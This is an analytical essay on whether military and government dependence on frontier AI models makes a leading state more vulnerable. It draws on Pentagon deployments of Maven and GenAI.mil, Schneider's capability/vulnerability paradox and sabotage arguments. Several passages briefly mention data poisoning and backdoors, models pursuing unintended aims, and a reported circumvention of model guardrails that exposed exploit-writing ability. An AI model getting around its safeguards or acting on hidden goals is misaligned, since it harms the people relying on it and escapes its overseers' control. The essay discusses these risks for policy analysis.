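# Does leading in AI make a state more vulnerable through dependence on its own models?

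## How governments and militaries depend on AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models available. A few companies, mostly in the United States, build them, and governments have begun to use them to draft paperwork, sift intelligence and plan military strikes. A state whose companies lead the field can give its soldiers and officials better tools than its rivals have. But those soldiers and officials may come to rely on the tools so heavily that losing a model, or using a faulty one, would do serious harm. Researchers disagree about whether this risk can outweigh the advantage and leave a leading state more exposed than it was before.

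Most of the public evidence concerns the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

### Leading, depending and being vulnerable

The debate often conflates leading in AI, depending on it and being vulnerable because of it. A state leads in AI when its laboratories build better models than anyone else's, or when its institutions adopt models sooner. It depends on AI when its offices rely on a model so heavily that losing it would leave them worse at their task than before they adopted it. It is vulnerable when such a loss is a realistic possibility and the state could not make up for it without unacceptable expense or disruption.

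That definition of dependence is stricter than everyday usage. A staff officer who loses the chatbot he uses to draft memos can draft them by hand with some inconvenience, but an office that let its drafters go when it adopted the chatbot has no one left to do the work. The three conditions also do not always occur together. A state may lead in AI but leave its own models largely unused, an ally may depend on models it could never build, and a heavily dependent office may be in little danger because a second supplier is available.

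The standard terms for distinguishing dependence from vulnerability come from *Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), which used them to explain oil shocks and currency crises. Sensitivity is the harm an outside event does before the affected state changes its policies, and vulnerability is the harm that remains after the state has changed them. If two countries each import 35 percent of their oil and are equally sensitive to a price rise, but only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

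Keohane and Nye also graph the idea, with cost on one axis and time on the other, so that the area under a country's line is its total cost. In their example, country A suffers more than country B at first, but A then changes its policy and brings its costs almost to nothing by the third period, while B's costs continue. Ranking the two countries by their costs on the day of the shock would therefore give the wrong order. For the same reason, they warn against judging vulnerability by import share. The United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but its vulnerability also depended on how much time and money substitutes would take. Similarly, the number of soldiers who use a chatbot doesn't show how vulnerable a military is unless we also know how much time and money it would take to replace the chatbot.

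The scheme needs two adjustments for AI. First, Keohane and Nye wrote about relations between countries, whereas the Pentagon's main suppliers are American companies, and a shock may start with a supplier, a rival's hackers, the model itself or the government's own decision to drop a product. Second, they measured adjustment over long periods, sometimes decades, and a war may not allow that much time. A force that needs six months to install a replacement model is hardly vulnerable in peacetime. But in 2026 US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, according to an official count reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Over such a short period, sensitivity matters most, because that force could not replace its model in time.

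### From the laboratory to the user

Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, reached military users through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for turning surveillance data into targets, which is built by the data company Palantir. This is the best documented route from a laboratory to a military user. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over contract terms and replaced Claude with other companies' models, which presumably reach users in much the same way.

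A model's route to governments and militaries starts with training, when Anthropic's engineers produce the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model. Training can also introduce flaws, because an attacker may have planted material in the training data or the model may have learned aims that its developers did not intend. The developer also writes the terms of use and decides whether to keep supplying new versions.

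The weights need computers to run on. In November 2024 Anthropic joined with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to offer its models to US defence and intelligence agencies, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. A cloud provider supplies the computers, and users lose the model if that capacity fails or runs short. Shortage is already a worry. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, and that secure ones are very expensive.

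Classified networks also make it harder to switch models, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic was the first frontier company to get its models onto such networks. When the Pentagon wanted other models, its technology chief, Emil Michael, found that integrating them took so much work that he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily".

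Palantir is the integrator, the contractor that builds another company's model into a working government system. It connects the language model to the rest of Maven through a software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Commercial customers of that platform choose a model from a catalogue, but Maven's users had Claude. Palantir's tools let them ask questions about uploaded documents, set up assistants and build small programs that call the model. The integrator therefore has considerable influence over what data the model receives and how its answers appear on screen. A fault or hidden change in the software layer could mislead people even if the model worked as its maker intended.

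The end user is an analyst or a targeting officer. Computer-vision models, which are separate from Claude and much narrower, find objects in drone or satellite video and draw yellow boxes around them. A person checks the labels. The language model can process thousands of these detections, look for patterns over time and help develop courses of action. Maven then proposes and ranks the forces that could carry out a strike. The officer compares them by time, distance and fuel, and the order goes out from the same screen.

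Any of these outputs may be wrong. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) cite 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. They know of no newer public figure, so the gap may have closed or grown since.

A developer appears to have little control over its model once it is running inside a classified network. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot see its models there and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Google's agreement for classified work gives the company no veto over lawful operations, according to press reports cited in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). If both accounts are right, a state is more likely to lose access gradually, through a lapsed contract, a government ban or a developer's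 refusal to supply the next version. The Pentagon wants each new release within a month, so updates are frequent, and each one is another chance for error or tampering.

### How far the Pentagon has gone

The one-month demand comes from the strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, which requires vendors to be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. President Trump repeated this target in a national security memorandum in June. In the January memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and launched seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Commanders whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Hegseth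 wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between a model's aims and those of the people who build and use it.

The same memorandum requires managers who buy AI systems to insist on open, modular interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. This requirement would reduce vulnerability if officials followed it.

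Adoption has lagged behind orders of this kind. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of the seven projects. Although Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, the two fear that adoption will stay limited to a handful of early-adopter offices without more engineers, computing and testing.

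GenAI.mil, the most widespread deployment, gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Before then, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, by Michael's count in DefenseScoop (2026). The platform had drawn 1.3 million users by May 2026, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, and 1.7 million by the end of August, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Mazol said that roughly half a million of them use it almost every day, as reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official. The two figures conflict unless the officials counted different things, and the lower one is safer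 to use because the department has also published it.

On August 31 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The military version of ChatGPT serves "document-heavy unclassified work" such as planning, policy and logistics, according to *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, a release on the Air Force Personnel Center's website. An office that loses one chatbot can now use the other two, but an outage of the shared platform would cut off access to all three.

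Staff have also built their own agents with a tool that Google added in March, which Kelly (2026) introduced in *Gemini for Government*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that an official named Glassman put the number of agents at 100,000 in April. The Department of War wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in May. Neither defined an agent, so the counts may treat a saved set of instructions for filling in a form the same as a program that helps run a supply office.

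It is unclear how much anyone would miss GenAI.mil. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) cites an unnamed official who said in September that the platform had no API access, so other software could not call its models. The official could not build agents or use the models inside an email inbox, and said that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. This is one person's experience, and the remark about agents is hard to reconcile with the official counts, so access may differ between offices. But people can do without a tool that cannot reach their inbox. Some use is also mandatory. A second official told Vincent about refusing to look at any staff work that had not been through AI at least once, and Hegseth has told every member of the department to log in.

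Light use of AI models could turn into dependence as staff leave, even if the software doesn't change. The Pentagon has shed staff through a resignation programme. Glassman said in the same April remarks that it had lost some very good people, that the pressure on staff numbers would continue, and that GenAI.mil had arrived at the same time. Where a model replaces someone who left, the Pentagon can no longer do that work the old way.

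The US military relies more heavily on Maven. DefenseScoop (2026) described how the system began by identifying objects and now tracks targets and recommends weapons. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025, 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps then opened it to every command. The wider licence that allowed this took effect on October 1, according to Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. In March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, which is a formal, lasting item in the defence budget. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in fiscal year 2027.

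The military's use of Maven starts to fit the strict definition of dependence. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* reports that instructors are training officers to do on Maven what they used to do on older command-post software. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that the CSIS analysts cite. If Maven stopped working, those 20 soldiers, working by hand, would be far slower than the 2003 cell was.

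Depending on Maven does not necessarily mean depending on a frontier model, however. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. The CSIS analysts draw on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, in which an anonymous official credits computer vision with making targeting ten times faster and language models with making it a further five times faster. If that is roughly right, Maven without its language model would lose four-fifths of its speed but still be ten times faster than the methods it replaced. In Keohane and Nye's terms, such a loss would be a large sensitivity, and how long it lasted would depend on how soon another model could take over.

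The Pentagon also had the fewest alternatives for classified work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that security agencies used Claude for "mission-critical" purposes, including intelligence analysis. Michael has since called relying on any single model a mistake, regardless of supplier. On May 1, 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their products on its classified networks. These agreements do not provide eight interchangeable models, because Oracle and Amazon Web Services are chiefly cloud providers and NVIDIA is chiefly a chip designer. AI use on these networks is still set to grow. Mazol has promised frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks. Lawrence (2026) reported in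 *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon began a pilot in October in which AI will manage the classification of sensitive information.

### China and Britain

Public information on how governments and militaries use AI models is much scarcer outside the United States. China is the other main builder of advanced models, but its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, don't publish a count of users as the Pentagon does. Chinese scholars write in detail about American use, as in the Fudan University study of the eight agreements, but public evidence of China's own use is scattered. In 2024, researchers at institutes linked to the People's Liberation Army published a paper on ChatBIT, a military question-answering model they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The paper is evidence of interest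 and skill, but it doesn't show whether any unit relies on ChatBIT. It also suggests a different pattern of dependence from the American one, because anyone can download an open-weight model and keep running it without its developer's permission or help.

Britain is closer to a state that depends on AI without leading in it. In September 2025 its government announced a partnership with Palantir on AI for military decision-making and targeting, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. That sum is a ceiling and may never be spent. NATO had bought its own version of Maven six months earlier. Allies that build their targeting around an American integrator take on the risks of the American supply chain but have less say over it than Washington does.

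### How dependence could hurt

Dependence on AI models could harm a state in four ways.

- Withdrawal: users lose the model because a developer stops supplying it, a government bans it, or the computers that run it fail. The damage depends on the fallback, which may be another model, an older system or trained people.
- Tampering: an adversary changes the model while leaving it in service. One method is data poisoning, in which the attacker plants material in the training data. The result may be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.
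- Misalignment: the model pursues aims that neither its developers nor its users intended. No enemy need be involved, and a second model with similar training might share the fault.
- Shared failure: many offices use the same model, or different models on the same platform, and all of them go wrong together. Engineers call a component whose loss stops a whole system a single point of failure. When supposedly separate systems fail at once for one shared reason, they speak of common-cause failure.

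## The view that leading in AI makes a state more vulnerable

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has made the fullest case that a technological lead can leave a military more exposed. She set out this "capability/vulnerability paradox" in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report is about computer networks, the data links and processing centres that let a soldier with a tablet coordinate an air strike. She argued that these networks had made American forces far more effective but had also given rivals something to attack, and that in a crisis both sides would have reason to attack early.

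### Three degrees of reliance

Schneider sorted militaries by what they could still do if their digital systems stopped working. A digitally independent force hardly uses such systems. It aims its weapons by line of sight, sends orders by cable and radio, and struggles to coordinate units over long distances. Her examples were Cuba and Zimbabwe, which she thought were in this group because they lacked the money or need for digital systems, not because of a strategy. A digitally enabled force fights better with networks but can fight without them. For example, its radar crews may receive targeting data from elsewhere but can find targets with their own equipment if the link fails. Schneider put most countries in this group, including Japan, South Korea, Iran and Brazil. A digitally dependent force has given up the older methods and plans its campaigns on the assumption that its networks will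 work. In 2016 she thought that few states, if any, had gone that far, though the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving that way.

Two forces could own identical equipment and still fall into different groups, because one of them kept its old radios and the people trained to use them. Schneider then set capability against vulnerability:

| | High vulnerability | Low vulnerability |
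|---|---|---|
| High capability | Digitally dependent: most capable, most likely to enter a war inadvertently | Not possible with current technology |
| Medium capability | Digitally enabled | Digitally enabled: most stable, the best case |
| Low capability | Digitally incompetent | Digitally independent: least likely to win, least likely to enter a war inadvertently |

Much of the argument rests on the top right-hand cell, a force that is both highly capable and hard to attack. If such a force were possible, the paradox would disappear. Schneider ruled it out because most experts at the time believed that attackers in cyberspace had an advantage over defenders, so each new connected weapon gave defenders more to protect than they could manage. She allowed that new technology might change this.

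Her clearest example is the radar that guides a surface-to-air missile. The analogue version requires long training and has a display that is hard to interpret, and headquarters can send it only a few targets. The digital version is easy to read, takes in targets from other sensors and counters jamming automatically. For the SA-3, a Soviet-designed missile system, the advertised probability of destroying a target is 0.5 with the analogue equipment and between 0.72 and 0.99 with the digital upgrade. Advertised figures probably overstate performance, but even an increase to 0.72 is a large gain.

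The upgrade also lets an attacker get in through the network, the software or hardware that outside suppliers made. An attacker could shut the radar down, as Israel reportedly did to Syrian air defences in 2007, or make it show a false picture. A crew that has only used the automatic display may not notice the deception. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) announces an essay by Emelia Probasco on how AI could affect human judgement in the armed forces.

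Schneider found the same pattern in the F-35 fighter, whose maintenance network replaced handwritten logs. A US Navy team testing the network's defences broke in undetected. She concluded that hackers who reached the maintenance system could ground a whole fleet if the crews had no manual backup. Because the aircraft share a network, an attack on it could have a wider effect than damage to one radar, which stops a single battery from firing its missiles.

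### Why both sides may want to strike first

Schneider argues that digital dependence gives both sides a first-strike incentive, meaning a reason to attack early in a crisis because waiting risks losing an advantage. The weaker side can't win while the stronger side's networks work, so its best chance is to cripple them at the start. The stronger side knows it would fight badly after such an attack, so it has reason to destroy the weaker side's means of attack first. It may therefore start a war out of fear for its networks, even if it would comfortably win an ordinary one.

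The weaker side's incentive to disable the leader's networks also grows with the leader's advantage. If those networks supply most of the stronger force's superiority, disabling them does more to even the contest than anything the weaker side could build. Nordquist (2018), then a US Air Force captain, argued in *The New Matrix of War* that an adversary need not match American forces if it can stop them from using what they have.

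Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, had reached a related conclusion with an argument that does not depend on a first strike. In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), he wrote that digital systems "nourish us, but at the same time they weaken and poison us". He traced the weakness to the same properties that make the systems useful. Keeping data in one place makes an organisation more efficient but also increases what a single intruder can steal or corrupt. Complex software does more, but it contains more flaws and makes intrusions harder to detect. In a later talk, *Inherent Cyber Insecurity and Our National Security*, he called the insecurity ineradicable.

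Danzig did not expect to remove the weakness, so he proposed a minimum standard. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*, he wanted to keep cyber insecurity from ever leaving the country unwilling or unable to act on a decision fundamental to its security. Schneider's first-strike argument leaves out the case in which the country is unwilling to act. A president who suspects that a rival has tampered with the military's systems might back down in a crisis. The rival would then gain from the dependence without attacking anything, even if it had not tampered with the systems.

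### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows why dependence can look sensible until an enemy is taken into account. Suppose a force without AI has a fighting strength of 100. An enabled force, which uses AI but keeps its old methods, has a strength of 140 when its AI works and 100 when it fails. A dependent force, which gave up those methods and put the savings into more AI, has 160 when its AI works and 60 when it fails.

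Let *p* be the probability that the AI is out of action when fighting begins. The average strengths are:

- enabled force: 140(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 140 − 40*p*
- dependent force: 160(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 160 − 100*p*

| | AI working | AI lost | Average if *p* = 0.02 | Average if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Enabled | 140 | 100 | 139.2 | 120 |
| Dependent | 160 | 60 | 158 | 110 |

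The two averages are equal when *p* is one third, and above that the enabled force does better. The dependent force is still stronger on average than a force with no AI until *p* reaches 0.6. Few armies would keep a system that failed by accident so often. If outages happened only by chance and took up 2 percent of the time, a defence ministry that cared about average strength would choose dependence.

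Those averages are a poor guide if a rival can choose when to attack, because it can wait for an outage or cause one. The ministry then has to consider its worst case, which is 100 for the enabled force and 60 for the dependent one, down from the 100 that force had before adopting AI.

Suppose the rival has a strength of 90 and the stronger side always wins. Unless the rival knocks out the AI, it loses to all three forces. If it does knock out the AI, it still loses to the enabled force but beats the dependent one, so it has a reason to strike first only against the dependent force. The dependent force also has a reason to strike first. If it does so and destroys the rival's means of attack, it fights at 160 against 90, but if it waits and the rival's attack works, it fights at 60 against 90. The enabled force wins in either case, so it can wait.

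This all assumes that the rival is confident its attack will work. If it thinks the attack has a 20 percent chance of disabling the AI, starting a war means an 80 percent chance of facing a force of 160. If it thinks the chance is 90 percent, war looks much more attractive. A rival's confidence may therefore matter as much as the leader's actual weakness, and Schneider's later research has moved toward this view.

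The example also assumes that the dependent force ends up less capable than when it began, which may not be true of real forces. If Maven's users lost only its language model, they would probably still work much faster than they did before Maven, because computer vision accounts for a large part of the gain. They might depend on Maven as a whole but be only enabled, in Schneider's sense, by the frontier model inside it.

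### Oil and earlier military revolutions

In 2019 Schneider extended the argument from computers to military revolutions in general, meaning technological changes large enough to alter how armies fight. In this version, the danger depends on how much a force's strength relies on the new technology and how easily rivals can exploit the weaknesses it creates. In *Article Review 137*, Grauer (2020) summarises the argument as implying that crises are less stable when either side relies on centralised information systems that a rival can attack, and more stable when both sides use diffuse networks that can survive the loss of a part.

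Her historical parallel, already in the CNAS report, is the internal combustion engine. Engines gave armies tanks and aircraft and made navies more effective, but those forces needed oil. Japan relied on imported oil in 1941, and an American embargo threatened to immobilise its navy. Schneider writes that this weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. Lehmann (2009) dates the embargo to July 1941, five months before the attack, and argues that the United States imposed it deliberately, as part of a policy that went back to the years after the First World War.

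The case supports only part of the paradox. Japan struck first partly because it feared losing oil, which its forces could not fight without. But the dependent state in Schneider's account of the digital age is the stronger one, and Japan was materially weaker than the United States. Japan also bought its oil from the country it was preparing to fight, while the Pentagon buys its models mostly from American companies. Oil was not the only cause, either. In a study of the 1941 decision for the Strategic Studies Institute, Record identifies Japanese aggression in East Asia as the root cause. He adds that American officials underestimated how much fear and honour influenced Japan's leaders, and that those leaders overestimated their own fighting ability.

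Other states that lacked oil behaved differently. Germany in the early Nazi years, for example, turned to oil alliances and conservation at home (Kelanic 2020). Kelanic attributes the difference to how far a state's oil production falls short of what its plans require and how easily an enemy could interrupt its imports. *The petroleum paradox* (Kelanic 2016) describes three ways for states to protect themselves, through self-sufficiency, indirect control of supplies or direct control of them, with war to seize oil territory as the extreme case.

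Kelanic's two variables also help separate leading in AI from depending on it. A state whose own companies build the best models has almost no gap between what it produces and what it needs, while an ally that imports its models has a large one, so on that measure leadership makes a state safer. The leader's remaining vulnerability is the second variable, the chance that someone interrupts or corrupts the supply.

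Using a model doesn't consume it, which also weakens the parallel with oil. A navy burns its oil, so an embargo limits how long it can operate, and Japan's leaders knew that waiting would leave them with less. A military that holds a model's weights can copy them to any site with suitable computers. The computers are harder to replace, so a rival that destroyed enough of them might put the military under some of the pressure that Japan felt. A dispute with a supplier would not have that effect while the existing model kept running.

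Oil shows why a state may not be able to stay out of AI. *Oil and Military Effectiveness*, a book chapter, describes how even countries without oil had to adopt oil-fuelled weapons after the First World War, because coal-powered transport could no longer compete. If AI gives a similar advantage, a state that refuses it in order to stay independent may lose. States that have to adopt AI can still choose how much of their older capacity to keep.

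### From networks to AI models

Schneider's original argument was about networks, and some of its steps fit AI models better than others. In *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox*, a short restatement in The National Interest, she wrote that digital technology might be a special case because attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and because digital systems work as infrastructure, so a flaw can spread through whole operations instead of staying in one weapon.

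The point about infrastructure applies to Maven with little change. A fault in its language model could affect every user who relies on it, while a faulty rifle design affects only the soldiers who carry that rifle.

The claim that attackers have the advantage needs new evidence. A model on a classified network sits behind the network's own defences, so a rival must first get past those or interfere earlier, while the developer is gathering data or training the model. General-purpose AI does have weaknesses that older software lacked, and Foreign Policy (2026) describes such systems as prone to novel kinds of failure and vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. But these weaknesses don't show that a foreign intelligence service could cause a particular failure on a chosen day, as the worked example requires. The argument about networks also can't establish that armed forces have given up their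 other ways of working, which depends on what each office has kept.

Schneider (2026) updates her own argument about centralisation in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, using percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks break down as they lose parts. A network of many small nodes with many paths between them can keep working after losing a large number of nodes at random, while a network with a few large hubs and few paths can collapse after losing a handful. States sometimes choose the more centralised network anyway because it is cheaper, faster and easier to control.

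AI makes military intelligence more resilient in some ways and more vulnerable in others. During most of the nuclear age, warning of a missile launch came from a few satellites, so losing one mattered a great deal. Forces now draw on many sensors in space, in the air and under water, and AI can combine their data and maintain a usable picture when some sensors fail. But AI needs that data in a small number of processing centres. Forces then depend on these centres, many of which serve both nuclear and conventional operations. A rival that attacked one in a conventional war might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

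Schneider worries more about someone altering the data than about hackers shutting down a hub. Operators who don't understand how an algorithm reached its result can't tell which part of it to doubt, so a small manipulation may lead them to distrust everything. She doesn't think hackers could easily shut down a hub. An attack on its power or cooling would probably have only brief effects, since such sites should have backups, and breaking into its encrypted links usually requires physical access or being nearby.

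In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review interview, she illustrated the problem with an experience from the early 2000s, when she was a young lieutenant in South Korea watching a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. When an alarming track appeared, a more experienced colleague explained that only a few sensors were working at that hour and that they tended to malfunction in known ways. She could discount that track and still trust the rest. With today's number of sensors, she said, she would either believe everything or believe nothing.

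In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider applies this to military AI. She expects enemies to target and deceive models, training data and users in wartime. Users may attack the wrong thing if they believe every answer, and will be unable to act if they believe none. Such deception is harsher than the worked example, in which a force knows when it has lost its AI. A force that keeps following a corrupted model could do worse than 60, because it would send its troops and weapons to the wrong places.

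### Sabotage of leading AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a leading state faces a different danger, attack by its rivals. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building AI far more capable than people would frighten its rivals, because it might use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and harm everyone. Rivals would therefore have a reason to disable the project before it finished. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, go on to cyberattacks on data centres and, in the last resort, bomb them.

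The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They see some good in it, because a government that expects sabotage has less reason to race recklessly for a decisive lead. But the leading project still attracts attacks that a lesser one would not.

Leading in AI gives rivals a reason to sabotage a state's laboratories, even if the state doesn't depend on its own models. A country could run the most advanced laboratory in the world while its army used no AI, and the laboratory would still be a target. An ally whose army relied entirely on imported models would not give rivals that target. Spare models and trained staff protect a dependent force against an outage, but they don't reassure a rival that fears what the laboratory will build next.

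The two dangers could overlap if a state trained new models in the same data centres that ran its existing military ones, because an attack meant to stop a future system would also disable tools already in use. Otherwise they remain separate. The case for sabotage also has gaps, since a rival would have to know how close the project was to success, believe that an attack would delay it by more than a few weeks, and accept the retaliation that might follow.

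### Objections and replies

Some scholars doubt that new technology does much to cause wars. Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge edited the 2019 journal issue containing Schneider's article. Grauer reports that they found very few technologies have fundamentally changed international conflict. Talmadge's article in that issue examined Cold War advances in nuclear weapons, targeting and command systems. She concluded that these advances rarely created pressure to escalate by themselves, though they could speed up pressures that came from politics or military plans.

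Schneider largely agrees with this objection. In her essay on military AI, she rejects the old idea that railways and telegraphs caused the First World War, and blames the people who thought they could use them to win. Her paradox still holds in a narrower form, in which dependence can make an existing crisis more dangerous but something else has to cause it.

A second criticism concerns the empty cell in the 2016 table. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in another article that Grauer reviews, modelled what happens as states invest more in cyber weapons. In their model, attackers gain at first, but with further investment the advantage passes to defenders. If AI systems follow the same course, a force might eventually be both highly capable and hard to attack. The Pentagon may not benefit, however, because it wants new models almost as soon as they come out. Defenders would keep having to start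 again on an unfamiliar system, and the military might spend years in the phase that favours attackers.

Uncertainty may also hold attackers back. Michael Horowitz, writing about autonomous weapons in the same issue, thought their speed might encourage first strikes, but an attacker's doubts about its own weapons and about how the enemy's would respond could discourage them. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* cites studies of large sets of cyber incidents, along with war games and survey experiments, that found no link between hacking and more violent crises. Schneider had expected the opposite, but she told the Texas National Security Review that uncertainty about cyberattacks made the players in her games anxious and slow, and mostly led to restraint.

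Schneider argues that certainty is a greater danger than fear. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) analysed war games to compare confidence, perhaps misplaced, with fear as a path to escalation. In Schneider's later account, players were on the brink of nuclear war with no good way out, and some received a cyber weapon to use against the enemy's nuclear command system. The rules warned that its effects might be limited or brief. Many players disregarded the warning, and those with little knowledge of nuclear strategy were more willing to use the weapon and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal. She now argues that a rival is more likely to strike a state that has put its data in a few known places, because the rival can be confident of blinding it.

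These findings suggest that attackers with a promising weapon may persuade themselves to use it. They give less support to the other half of the paradox, that a powerful state will start a war because it fears for its own networks, since fear and doubt tended to slow the players down. The games also concerned nuclear command systems, and a rival might be less sure that it could disable an AI model whose copies and backups it cannot see.

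American power is a problem for this argument, because a state that disabled US networks would still face a nuclear-armed country with large forces and strong reason to retaliate. Schneider accepted in 2016 that a digital force would deter its enemies in most situations. But deterrence weakens once a rival believes that war is coming anyway, because it then only has to decide whether to fight before or after the other side has used its networks.

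The most practical objection is that a leader can escape the paradox by staying enabled, as Schneider recommends. She wants weapons that can also work manually, crews who train without their data links, and campaign plans that still work when a network fails. She admits that it would be hard to persuade militaries to do this, because old systems cost money to keep and practice with them takes time away from better ones. In the worked example, a force that stays enabled gives up 20 points of strength when its AI works to be 40 points stronger when it doesn't. Commanders would notice the 20-point loss in every exercise, but they would need the extra 40 only if the AI failed in combat.

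## The view that leading in AI makes a state safer

Schneider compares a state that relies on its digital systems with the same state before it adopted them. People who think that leading in AI makes a state safer instead compare the leader with a state that has fallen behind. Once some countries have frontier models, a country without its own can use foreign models, use weaker ones or go without, and each choice has dangers that the leader avoids. No single author has made the whole case, which draws on work on export controls, economic coercion, software security and military planning. Some of those writers would probably reject its conclusion.

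### What a laggard can do

A country that uses foreign models can lose them within days. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes one such case. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Officials reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' guardrails, which exposed their full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. On June 26 the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence rule for one of the models, and international access to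 the more widely used one returned on July 1.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it alarmed allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. A government that can choose whose access to restore can also bargain over that access. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

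Almost no country can build a model that rivals the leading ones. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, cite estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, a single large run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A single frontier training cluster also draws some 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. The computing needed to reach any fixed level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so a determined state can always match last year's model, but its enemies may have a better one by then.

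Open-weight models are a cheaper way to stay close. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released one called Kimi K3, and British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of the best closed models. They tested it on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less hacking help from them. Even so, a country relying on K3 last summer would have had a capable general model that was well behind the best closed models at hacking.

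Russia appears to have taken this route. In early 2026, Stephen Bryen, a former US deputy undersecretary of defense, described Russia's Svod system in Asia Times as combining satellite images, drone video and reconnaissance reports into one map and suggesting tactical options to officers. According to Bryen, its developers adapted Mistral, a French model, and Meta's Llama to read intelligence reports, and there is growing evidence that they also use Qwen, from China's Alibaba. They run the models on servers with no outside connection. The tablets at the front often contain smuggled or Chinese chips, and regional command centres use Nvidia processors obtained through intermediaries. This is one writer's account, so the details may be wrong.

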